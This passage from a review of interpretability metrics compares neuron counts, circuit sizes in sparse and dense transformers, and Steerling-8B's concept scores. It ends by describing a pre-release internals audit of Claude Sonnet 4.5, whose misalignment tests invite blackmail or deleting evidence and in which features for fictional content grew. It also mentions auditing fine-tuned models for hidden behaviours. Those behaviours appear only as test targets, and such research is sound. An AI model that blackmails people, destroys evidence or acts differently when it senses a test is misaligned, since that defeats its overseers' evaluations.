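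By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project on automated explanations, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The tools, the models and the definition of success all changed between that result and the 90% of neurons with one main job, so the difference doesn't measure how much more readable newer models are. In small samples that considered only strong activations, Cammarata's own figure rises to about 97% of neurons without arbitrary mixtures. A ranking by neurons would still need a fixed rule for the weakest activation that counts.

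A ranking would also need to specify whether explanations should cover what makes a neuron fire or how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The passages look unrelated, and the automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John", but someone who looked at the neuron's effect on the output would identify the word immediately. A model with many such neurons would do badly on the usual explanation score and well on one based on outputs.

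Tigges and colleagues ran a detection test on their neuron descriptions, and the language model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is encouraging, but even a vague description such as "something about geography" would rule out most random text. A comparison between models would need alternatives that nearly fit the description.

Neurons can also be counted as a share or a total, and the two can rank models differently. In inneratom-ai's test of open models, the largest Gemma 3 model was cleaner than the smallest by share, since it needed a smaller fraction of its neurons for each token, but it needed about 20 times as many neurons (about 286,000 versus 14,000). In Qwen3, the total rose about sixfold from the smallest model to the largest. The share is the right measure of whether a typical neuron matters on a given token, but someone who has to read every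 neuron behind a prediction needs the total.

Architecture can distort neuron counts as well. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few blocks, so each block processes only part of the text. Its neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai checked this in two such models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering program, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The check didn't include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. But anyone ranking mixture-of-experts models above ordinary ones would have to rule this explanation out.

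Neurons are even harder to compare with Mamba, which has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. When Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's neurons with the nearest equivalent in Mamba, the average correlation was 0.291, compared with 0.681 for SAE features. SAE features may therefore be better than neurons for comparing different architectures, though neurons may be better for comparing similar transformers.

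The right unit to count may also depend on the part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition (compressed, overlapping features) in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not in the MLP neurons. This is partly because the residual stream needs compression much more, and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The argument is informal and not based on measurement. If it is correct, researchers could count neurons in the MLP layers but would still need a learned dictionary for the residual stream, where Heap and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs.

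The case for neurons is stronger in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A developer could compare two models' error rates on the same detection test without deciding how many features either model has.

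## Circuit size in sparse and dense transformers

People who can interpret every neuron in a model may still be unable to follow a behaviour that involves thousands of them. Circuit size measures this difficulty by counting the parts or connections that a network needs for a task. A model with smaller circuits should take less work to understand, if the circuits accurately describe how it does the tasks.

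Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI with nearly all of their weights set to zero. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Both kinds of model were trained on Python code and compared using the same tasks and circuit-search procedure, so the comparison is better controlled than most. But the score counts connections, which the training method removes, so it isn't obvious how much of the 16-fold difference reflects simpler computation.

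### Training with one weight in a thousand

A weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, and a weight of zero means no connection. In a dense model, a neuron in an MLP layer can read from every channel of the residual stream and write to every channel. In the sparsest of Gao and colleagues' models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron has just a few connections and can't easily spread one concept over many channels.

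After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Training starts with a dense model and gradually reduces the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of the run. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point where Gao and colleagues later look for circuits.

Each of the 20 tasks is a simple choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two types support different operations.

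For each task, a search algorithm attaches an on/off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where the network reads from or writes to one residual channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data, which researchers call mean ablation. The search looks for the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which means that the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%. Gao and colleagues then count the edges, which are the nonzero weights that join the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over the tasks:

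score = (e₁ × e₂ × … × e₂₀)^(1/20)

The score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts, so one huge circuit can't dominate it. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370. A model with a lower score counts as more interpretable.

Holding the loss fixed matters because any circuit can be made smaller if a higher loss is acceptable. Gao and colleagues also retuned the search for each combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, so that the dense model wasn't pruned with settings that suited the sparse one.

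At every target loss Gao and colleagues tried, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both. The team has not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and its sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train special models a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

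### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps. First, two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type of mark.

In the second step, an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

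Two neurons, one query–key channel and one value channel perform most of this computation. They have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without having the task in mind first.

The researchers also tested their understanding of a second circuit. To decide whether to close one list or two nested ones, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If that is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a single one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence than a small edge count, because the researchers used their explanation to predict an error they hadn't yet seen.

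Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". They therefore interpreted the circuits for three tasks by hand, which took about one researcher-day per circuit. They chose these tasks because they seemed simple, so the checks don't show that the circuits for the other 17 tasks are as readable. Even among these three, they only partly understood the circuit for tracking a variable's type.

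They also tested whether someone could ignore how strongly a node fires, by replacing each node's range of values with just two, "on" and "off". At a fixed total size, this generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. Making the weights sparser therefore improves interpretability as measured by circuit size, but tends to worsen it by this second measure.

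### One function with 8 weights or 32

The number of edges depends on the basis, as the number of concept detectors did when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet. A small network with four inputs, four hidden neurons, four outputs and no activation function shows why. Each hidden neuron copies one input and each output copies one hidden neuron, so the network needs 4 + 4 = 8 nonzero weights.

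Now rotate the hidden layer, so that the four neurons hold these mixtures:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2
h₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2
h₃ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2
h₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

The output weights undo the mixing. The first output is (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)/2, which equals x₁ because the other inputs cancel. The new network computes the same function as the original, but it has 16 + 16 = 32 nonzero weights. The circuit that carries x₁ to the first output has 8 edges, compared with 2 in the original.

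A dense model's edge count therefore includes edges due to its basis as well as its computation, which is fair only if someone plans to read all 32 weights.

Nobody can rotate every part of a real transformer this way. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) points out that activation functions, such as ReLU in image networks, usually prevent it. But no such function acts on the residual stream itself, so in many transformers an engineer could rotate the stream and adjust the weights that write to and read from it without changing any output. Gao and colleagues count reads and writes of residual channels as nodes, so this part of a dense model's score depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

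The choice of nodes can greatly affect circuit size. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when the nodes were activations inside the MLP layers than when they were the outputs of those layers. They suggest that the activation function encourages features to line up with single activations, while nothing does this for the outputs. Changing the nodes, with the model's weights kept the same, made more difference than the 16-fold gap between Gao and colleagues' two kinds of model. It doesn't explain that gap, however, because Gao and colleagues used the same kinds of node in both.

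A fairer test would use the basis that suits the dense model best. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewriting a trained model's dense weight matrices as products of sparse ones. In GPT-2 and two Qwen models, this gave a better trade-off between circuit size and quality than learned sparse replacements did. So a dense model's circuits are large partly because of how researchers represent its weights.

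### Fewer edges without fewer nodes

Removing weights also lowers the edge count mechanically, even if no part of the computation becomes simpler. If a circuit keeps the same nodes, it should have about 3.3 times fewer edges when the model loses 70% of its weights, and 10 times fewer when it loses 90%.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found almost exactly this in a vision transformer. Zhang started with a trained dense model, removed 70% or 90% of its weights, and retrained what was left to recover accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang then searched for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's. Counted in nodes, they were slightly larger:

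| Model | Weights removed | Average circuit, as a share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 15.0% |
| Pruned, then retrained on labels | 70% | 15.8% |
| Pruned, then retrained on labels | 90% | 15.8% |

Pruning seems to make transformers much more interpretable if circuit size is measured in edges, but it brings no improvement if size is measured in nodes. Zhang prefers to count nodes because readers have to interpret them. Edges matter too, since a node with 3 connections is easier to trace than one with 300, so a score should report both.

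The circuits seem to be meaningful. In a model with 70% of its weights removed and no retraining, restoring the missing weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For the American alligator class, removing the weights cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring those in its circuit brought accuracy back to 92%.

Zhang's result doesn't carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' models, which were sparse for much of their training. Zhang suggests that such training can organise the computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) provides some support for this in a replication on small models of English stories that counts nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits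 on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models beat the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Training with sparse weights therefore seems to give a real reduction in circuit size, but nobody has shown a 16-fold reduction in nodes.

The search procedure may also inflate the dense model's edge count, because it switches off nodes rather than single edges, and the score then includes every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. Suppose ten neurons read from ten channels. In a dense model, the score counts all 100 connections even if only 15 matter to the task, whereas a sparse model might have only 15 to begin with. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better, but they chose nodes because the computation is simpler.

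### Reading weights one at a time

Another way to compare sparse and dense models is by whether people could understand their individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

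To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 0.009 of that increase, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else removes 0.001, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.9, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically, because a rule that always applies would otherwise get full recovery. The stricter, "robust" version of the test averages the score over ten new samples of text and requires that average to be reliably above what an uninformative rule would get.

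| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass the robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's sparse and dense models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. A developer who tested them only on the original text would find that the sparse model leads by less than two to one. On new text it leads by more than six to one, mainly because most of the dense model's rules fail to generalise.

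This is good evidence that sparse models are easier to read weight by weight, but the problem of the basis remains. In the network with 8 weights, removing one deletes a whole output. In the rotated network, removing one first-layer weight shifts each of the four outputs by a quarter of one input, which causes a quarter as much squared error. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that dense models had hardly any weights with a large individual effect, and weights with tiny effects are hard to test. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test.

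### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori's main worry is that the search can find circuits that the full model doesn't use. In one task, the model reads a short phrase about a named person and should continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

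The nonsense task is a null baseline for circuit size. It's reassuring that the real task needs fewer nodes, but a 30-node circuit on a task like this would not be evidence that the model had learned it. A wide sparse model also gives the search more nodes to choose from, which could make accidental circuits easier to find. A comparison of two models should therefore include a nonsense task for both.

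Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which usually gave much smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Drori now thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful, and warns against judging methods only by the size of the circuits they find at a given loss.

Normalisation, which let weak features through in the SoLU models, can also make a circuit look better than it is. In the rotated network above, suppose the search freezes every input except x₁ at zero and keeps only the hidden neuron h₁. The first output is then x₁/4, which is too weak, but a later rescaling step could restore it to full strength and make this fragment look like the whole mechanism. When Drori fixed the scale at the complete model's value, the circuits became much larger.

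This flaw can distort comparisons between models because it affects some more than others. Zhang stopped normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes, then removed that restriction. Without it, fidelity (agreement with the complete model beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.78 to 0.63 in the dense model, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 in a model with 90% of its weights removed. Pruned models can therefore appear to have smaller circuits when they don't. The order of the pictures during the search also mattered. On 20 classes, one pruned model's circuits exceeded the dense model's by 1.5 percentage points with the pictures shuffled and by 6.1 points with them sorted by class.

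Word choice can also affect circuit size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, continuing a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Rare tokens consistently gave larger circuits, yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance.

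Here the difference in size didn't reflect a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues' models learned from similar code, so word frequency probably doesn't explain their result. But word frequency could easily affect a comparison between models from two companies, because a word that is common in one training set may be rare in the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected nodes, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two models' circuits are therefore comparable only if researchers use the same rule for which connections to keep.

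### Choosing between circuits in one model

Other recent results cast doubt on claims about which circuit is right, but do less damage to a comparison of average sizes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task in the same model. They asked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the complete model's answers on new prompts. (For one task, they counted correct answers instead.)

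When Geng and colleagues replaced the switched-off signals with signals from other prompts, the score favored the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. When they used zeros instead, this rose to about 41%. They attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which put the remaining nodes in conditions that never occur in the complete model. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

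This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which of two circuits a model uses, but a smaller one for Gao and colleagues' comparison. In the pairs that the score misranked using signals from other prompts, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by only 1 or 2 percentage points on average. Errors of that size are unlikely to produce a 16-fold gap across 20 tasks. They would matter more if two models were close, or if they were more common in one model than in the other.

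Claims about what a circuit contains are less reliable than claims about its size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two standard methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in five models. The method apparently influenced a circuit's contents more than the task did. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), circuits for the same task from different methods scored 0.23, while circuits for different tasks from one of the methods scored 0.56.

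Results also depend on the size of the units that make up a circuit. Circuits made of whole heads and blocks were consistent across examples, but under one method, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied greatly between examples. A circuit with few, large units may therefore be small because it consists of components that the model uses for every task.

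In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found a similar contrast in models that predict steps in computer-checked proofs. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share many of their ten most important attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule, the overlap fell sharply. Circuit size gave a steadier ranking. When they compared models with different early training, the order stayed the same if they repeated the search or represented attention differently. That is encouraging for size as a score, but these rankings pooled models at five levels of sparsity, so they don't show whether a dense model and a sparse one would keep their order.

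### Circuit stability as a sign of capability

A developer might still learn something about a model's ability from a circuit measure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes that a model that has really learned a skill should use the same circuit for every version of it. Similarly, a person who knows how to add can use the same method for longer numbers.

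Sun doesn't cut the network down to a circuit. Instead, every edge e gets a number for its importance:

c(e) = average error without edge e − average error of the complete model

Sun calculates these numbers separately for each version of the task, ranks the edges by importance, and measures the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the edges are in the same order in both rankings. The model's stability is the average correlation over pairs of versions. If the task can be divided up in several ways, Sun uses the lowest average.

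Sun tried this on Gemma 2 2B, which has more than 79,000 edges by this definition. The task was to add two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 versions, one for each pair of lengths. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for similarity, the versions fell into about five groups. One group had the longer number first, and another had it second. Since a + b equals b + a, a model that had learned addition should treat those cases alike. Gemma didn't, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20%.

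The link between unstable circuits and uneven accuracy is plausible, and Sun reports similar links for logical expressions and questions about sport. But the number of groups depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 versions form a single group. Changing the lengths of the numbers also changes where the digits appear in the prompt, which could affect both the circuit and the accuracy without either causing the other. The addition experiment also covers only one model, so it can't show that a model with more stable circuits would outperform one with less stable ones.

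Results from training runs suggest caution about using such measures to rank models. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, through its training. The share of each example's circuit that recurred across a task peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The model scored around chance for most of training, so its circuits were most consistent when it could barely do the tasks. Their measure compares single examples instead of versions of a task, but a developer who used it to pick a checkpoint would probably pick one that had hardly begun to learn, as with the readability scores in Zimmermann and colleagues' ResNet-50. Circuit size has a similar problem, because Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens improved their models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

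In Zhang's vision transformer, classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy when Zhang removed 90% of the weights, with a correlation of about 0.4. The link remained after Zhang accounted for six other factors, including the model's uncertainty and its original accuracy on each class. A developer planning to compress that model could use circuit size to decide which classes to test most carefully afterwards.

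## A language model built around labelled concepts

Training with sparse weights makes a model's circuits smaller, but someone still has to work out what each part means. Researchers can also choose the meanings first. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. They listed more than 33,000 concepts before training and gave the model a separate direction for each one. They then measured four interpretability scores across many model sizes and concluded that larger models of this kind are easier to interpret.

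### Splitting a prediction into three parts

To make the list of concepts, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages with descriptive phrases. They grouped similar tags, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the passages of the training text with these concepts.

An ordinary language model passes its final hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed for a token) straight to the output layer. Steerling first writes the hidden state, h, as a sum:

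h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Each known concept has a learned direction and an activation between 0 and 1. The known part is the sum of each concept's activation times its direction. The discovered part is computed the same way, from 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder is what is left of h after subtracting the known and discovered parts.

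The output layer is linear. It gives each candidate word a score, called a logit, by multiplying h by that word's weights and adding up the results. Each logit therefore splits into the same three parts. Suppose h is (3, 2). The known concept "cooking" has activation 0.8 and direction (2.5, 0), so it contributes (2, 0). A discovered concept has activation 0.5 and direction (2, 2), so it contributes (1, 1), and the remainder is (0, 1). If the weights are (2, 1) for "salt" and (2.5, 0) for "sugar", the logits are:

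| Part | Value | Adds to "salt" | Adds to "sugar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept, "cooking" | (2, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| Discovered concept | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Remainder | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8 | 7.5 |

The model scores "salt" highest, and exactly 4 of that word's 8 points come from "cooking". The split is exact only because the remainder is defined as the total minus the concepts' contributions, so the columns would still add up if the "cooking" direction were random. The split is informative only if the directions represent the concepts they are named after and the remainder contributes little.

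### The four scores

Concept loss measures how well the known activations predict a passage's labels. It is a cross-entropy averaged over all 33,732 concepts, and lower is better. Steerling-8B scores 0.002, which needs to be compared with the score of a module that has learned nothing. When Madsen and colleagues tested their labelling model on 597,000 passages, it assigned 4.93 million labels, or about 8 per passage. With that many labels, a module that gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would score 0.0023, and one that used each concept's own frequency would score lower. Steerling-8B's score doesn't show whether its module has learned much, because 0.0023 also rounds to 0.002.

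Independence loss measures the overlap between the known and discovered parts, using the squared covariances between them. Lower is better, because when the parts overlap, the choice of which one to credit for a prediction is arbitrary. The score depends on the size of the activations. Doubling the activations in both parts raises it 16-fold, even though the parts are no more closely related. Using correlations instead of covariances would avoid this problem when comparing models.

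Concept contribution is the share of a logit that doesn't come from the remainder:

contribution = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

For "salt" this is 7/8, or 0.875, almost the same as Steerling-8B's average of 0.876. But the labelled concept supplies only half of that logit. A high contribution can come mostly from discovered concepts, which have no labels from the list, or from large known and discovered parts that cancel each other.

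The fourth score, alignment, measures how well the labels of known concepts fit the tokens that their directions make most likely. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, rates this fit from 1 to 5 for a sample of the concepts. The same model wrote the labels, so it may favour associations that people wouldn't share.

A small human study gives the labels some support. People who were shown words typical of a concept's passages rated the automatic label 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written. The ratings covered 34 concepts. The words came from the text rather than from Steerling's learned directions, so the study tested the list of labelled concepts rather than the model.

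Several of the scores also measure something close to what the model was trained to do. Training directly lowers concept loss and independence loss, and it raises contribution by shrinking the remainder. Alignment wasn't a target in the main training run, though a later stage trained the model to favour each concept's typical words. Good scores therefore show that the training worked as intended, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can understand the model.

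### Forecasting the scores of a larger model

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with the same concept list, some of which write from left to right and some of which, like Steerling, fill in masked tokens. They fitted each score to the number of parameters, P, and training tokens, D:

score = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

Here e is the value the score approaches as models grow, and A, B, α and β are also fitted. The sign is plus for scores that should fall and minus for scores that should rise. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, alignment improved mainly with more data, and contribution depended on both.

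These fits accounted for 62% to 94% of the variation between checkpoints (R² of 0.62 to 0.94). A simpler formula based only on total computation accounted for 49% to 75%. Some of the difference is automatic, because the first formula has five adjustable numbers and the simpler one has three.

The forecasts for Steerling-8B are a harder test because that model used about 250 times as much computation as the largest runs in the fits. The "measured" column shows results for the base model, before the team trained it to follow instructions.

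| Score | Better when | Forecast from computation | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Measured | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The forecasts for contribution and alignment were close. Independence loss, where lower is better, was below the simple formula's forecast but about 2.5 times as high as the detailed formula's. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post for a wider audience, presents the detailed formula as the better account but, for this score, reports only the simple formula's forecast, which makes the result look favourable. The technical report gives both forecasts.

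### Does size make these models easier to interpret?

The smaller models support a narrow version of the claim, since all four scores improved with more computation in both kinds of model. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such benefit from scale in image models, but those models were not trained to match a list of concepts.

The fixed list of concepts may explain part of the trend. The smallest model has to fit 33,732 concepts into a hidden state of 320 numbers, and the concept module makes up about 89% of its parameters. Steerling-8B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and the module makes up about 4% of its parameters. Guide Labs suggests that larger models separate concepts better because they have more room. That is plausible, but it means larger models are better at representing this particular list. They probably also learn more that isn't on the list, which neither concept loss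 nor alignment measures.

How a model is trained can matter as much as its size. In an experiment on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replaced the module's own concept predictions with the correct labels. Alignment reached about 3.7 when they kept doing this half the time, but phasing it out left alignment stalled near 2.6, with no visible effect on the model's other abilities. The final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero and some of the module's settings change, cut independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10 in the smaller models.

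Scores also changed during Steerling-8B's own training. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then fell, although the fitted formula predicts that it rises with more data. Independence loss stayed low for about two-thirds of the run and then climbed to around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the increase to the training schedule, which by then masked most of the input and supplied fewer correct labels. The loss fell to 1.55 in a further stage of training, but instruction training nearly doubled it. A developer can use these scores to compare sizes or checkpoints in this family only if the training recipe and stage are the same.

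The scores also did little to predict a practical failure. Near the end of the main run, the researchers tried to steer the model towards a chosen subject by adding that concept's direction to its hidden states. This often failed for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the direction was added. The extra stage of training included teaching the model to respond to such changes. Afterwards, the average rating for how clearly the chosen concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, while alignment rose only slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77.

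None of this shows whether Steerling is easier to understand than an ordinary transformer, which has no concept module and so none of the four scores. The report compares Steerling with other companies' models only on ability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%.

Researchers could get a fairer comparison by training the same module on top of a finished, frozen transformer. The split would still be exact because the remainder would absorb any mismatch. Both models would then have all four scores. If the ordinary model did nearly as well, building the concepts in from the start would have gained little.

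It would help if someone outside Guide Labs ran that comparison. The company chose the scores, trained the models and offers Steerling-8B as a product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It does openly describe the failed steering and the drifting scores in its technical report.

### Accurate concepts and poor explanations

Steerling extends an older design, the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then uses them to make its final prediction. An image classifier with this design might predict "black wing" and "short bill" before naming a bird. Researchers have studied these classifiers for longer and found that a model can predict concepts accurately by the usual measure even when those concepts explain its decisions badly.

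*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) tested such classifiers on bird photographs that people had labelled with 312 possible attributes. One model's predictions of whether each attribute was present or absent were 88.2% accurate, but its precision was only 18%, so fewer than one in five of the attributes it used were really there. Accuracy can be high despite low precision because most attributes are absent from any one bird. The paper's two example birds have 28 and 30 attributes, so a model that called everything absent would be at least 90% accurate on them. Steerling's concept loss has the same weakness to a greater degree, since about 99.98% of its labels are "absent".

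Panousis and Marcos propose a score called Clarity (unrelated to Guide Labs' product of the same name). It combines precision with accuracy on the final task and sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so one bad component drags down the whole score. The model with 18% precision had a sparsity of 0.98 and named the right bird 58.7% of the time, which gives a Clarity of 0.36. Another model had nearly the same concept accuracy, 90.1%, but its precision was 53% and its Clarity was 0.69.

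They also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked how likely the model was to have classified each image correctly. People's average trust in a method correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with its precision. The published regression figures imply that only about eight methods were compared, too few to show that Clarity is the better predictor. The study also measured trust, not understanding. People tended to trust more accurate classifiers slightly less, so the results don't show that they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

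Steerling's scores would be more useful if they included precision, the share of the concepts Steerling activates that are really in the passage. People could measure this by checking a sample of new passages, rather than relying on the labels from Steerling's labelling model. A language model rated the relevance of those labels to their passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means moderately present, so a module that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

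Even a precise set of concepts might not determine the prediction. Many newer bottleneck models add a side channel, which carries information that the concepts leave out. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a model whose side channel contains the answer. If its output layer is linear, anyone can see exactly how it reached its prediction, even though it didn't use the concepts.

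The Sidechannel Independence Score measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. Existing models trained only for accuracy generally scored low, and adding a penalty for relying on the side channel improved them substantially.

The result of this test could differ greatly from Steerling's concept contribution. In the example above, dropping the remainder lowers "salt" from 8 to 7 and leaves "sugar" at 7.5, so the prediction changes even though the concept contribution for "salt" was 0.875. A small remainder can change the prediction when two words are close. Researchers could run the test twice, first switching off only the remainder, then the discovered concepts as well. The second run would show how often the labelled concepts alone produce the same word.

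In a related experiment, Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and no remainder. Its contribution score was 1.0 by definition, but its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder and 25% for guessing. The remainder evidently improved accuracy. But the model without one learned that way from the start, so the result doesn't show how often Steerling-8B's predictions depend on its remainder.

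## Comparing versions of one model by safety-related features

Steerling's concept scores drifted during training, and features in ordinary models drift too. Some developers now use that drift as evidence about safety. They take two snapshots of one model, saved at different points in its training, find the features whose activity changed most, and check whether the changes look worrying. This avoids several problems of comparing unrelated models, but it can still be hard to tell which snapshot looks safer.

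The most detailed public example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a document that describes the model and its tests. Anthropic believes this was the first time anyone had audited the internals of a leading language model before its release.

### What grew inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then ran an early snapshot and the final model on eight sets of text and ranked features by how much their average activation per token changed between the two.

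Four of the sets were misalignment tests, which use invented scenarios that give the model a reason to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone or delete evidence. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for features outside the top ten.

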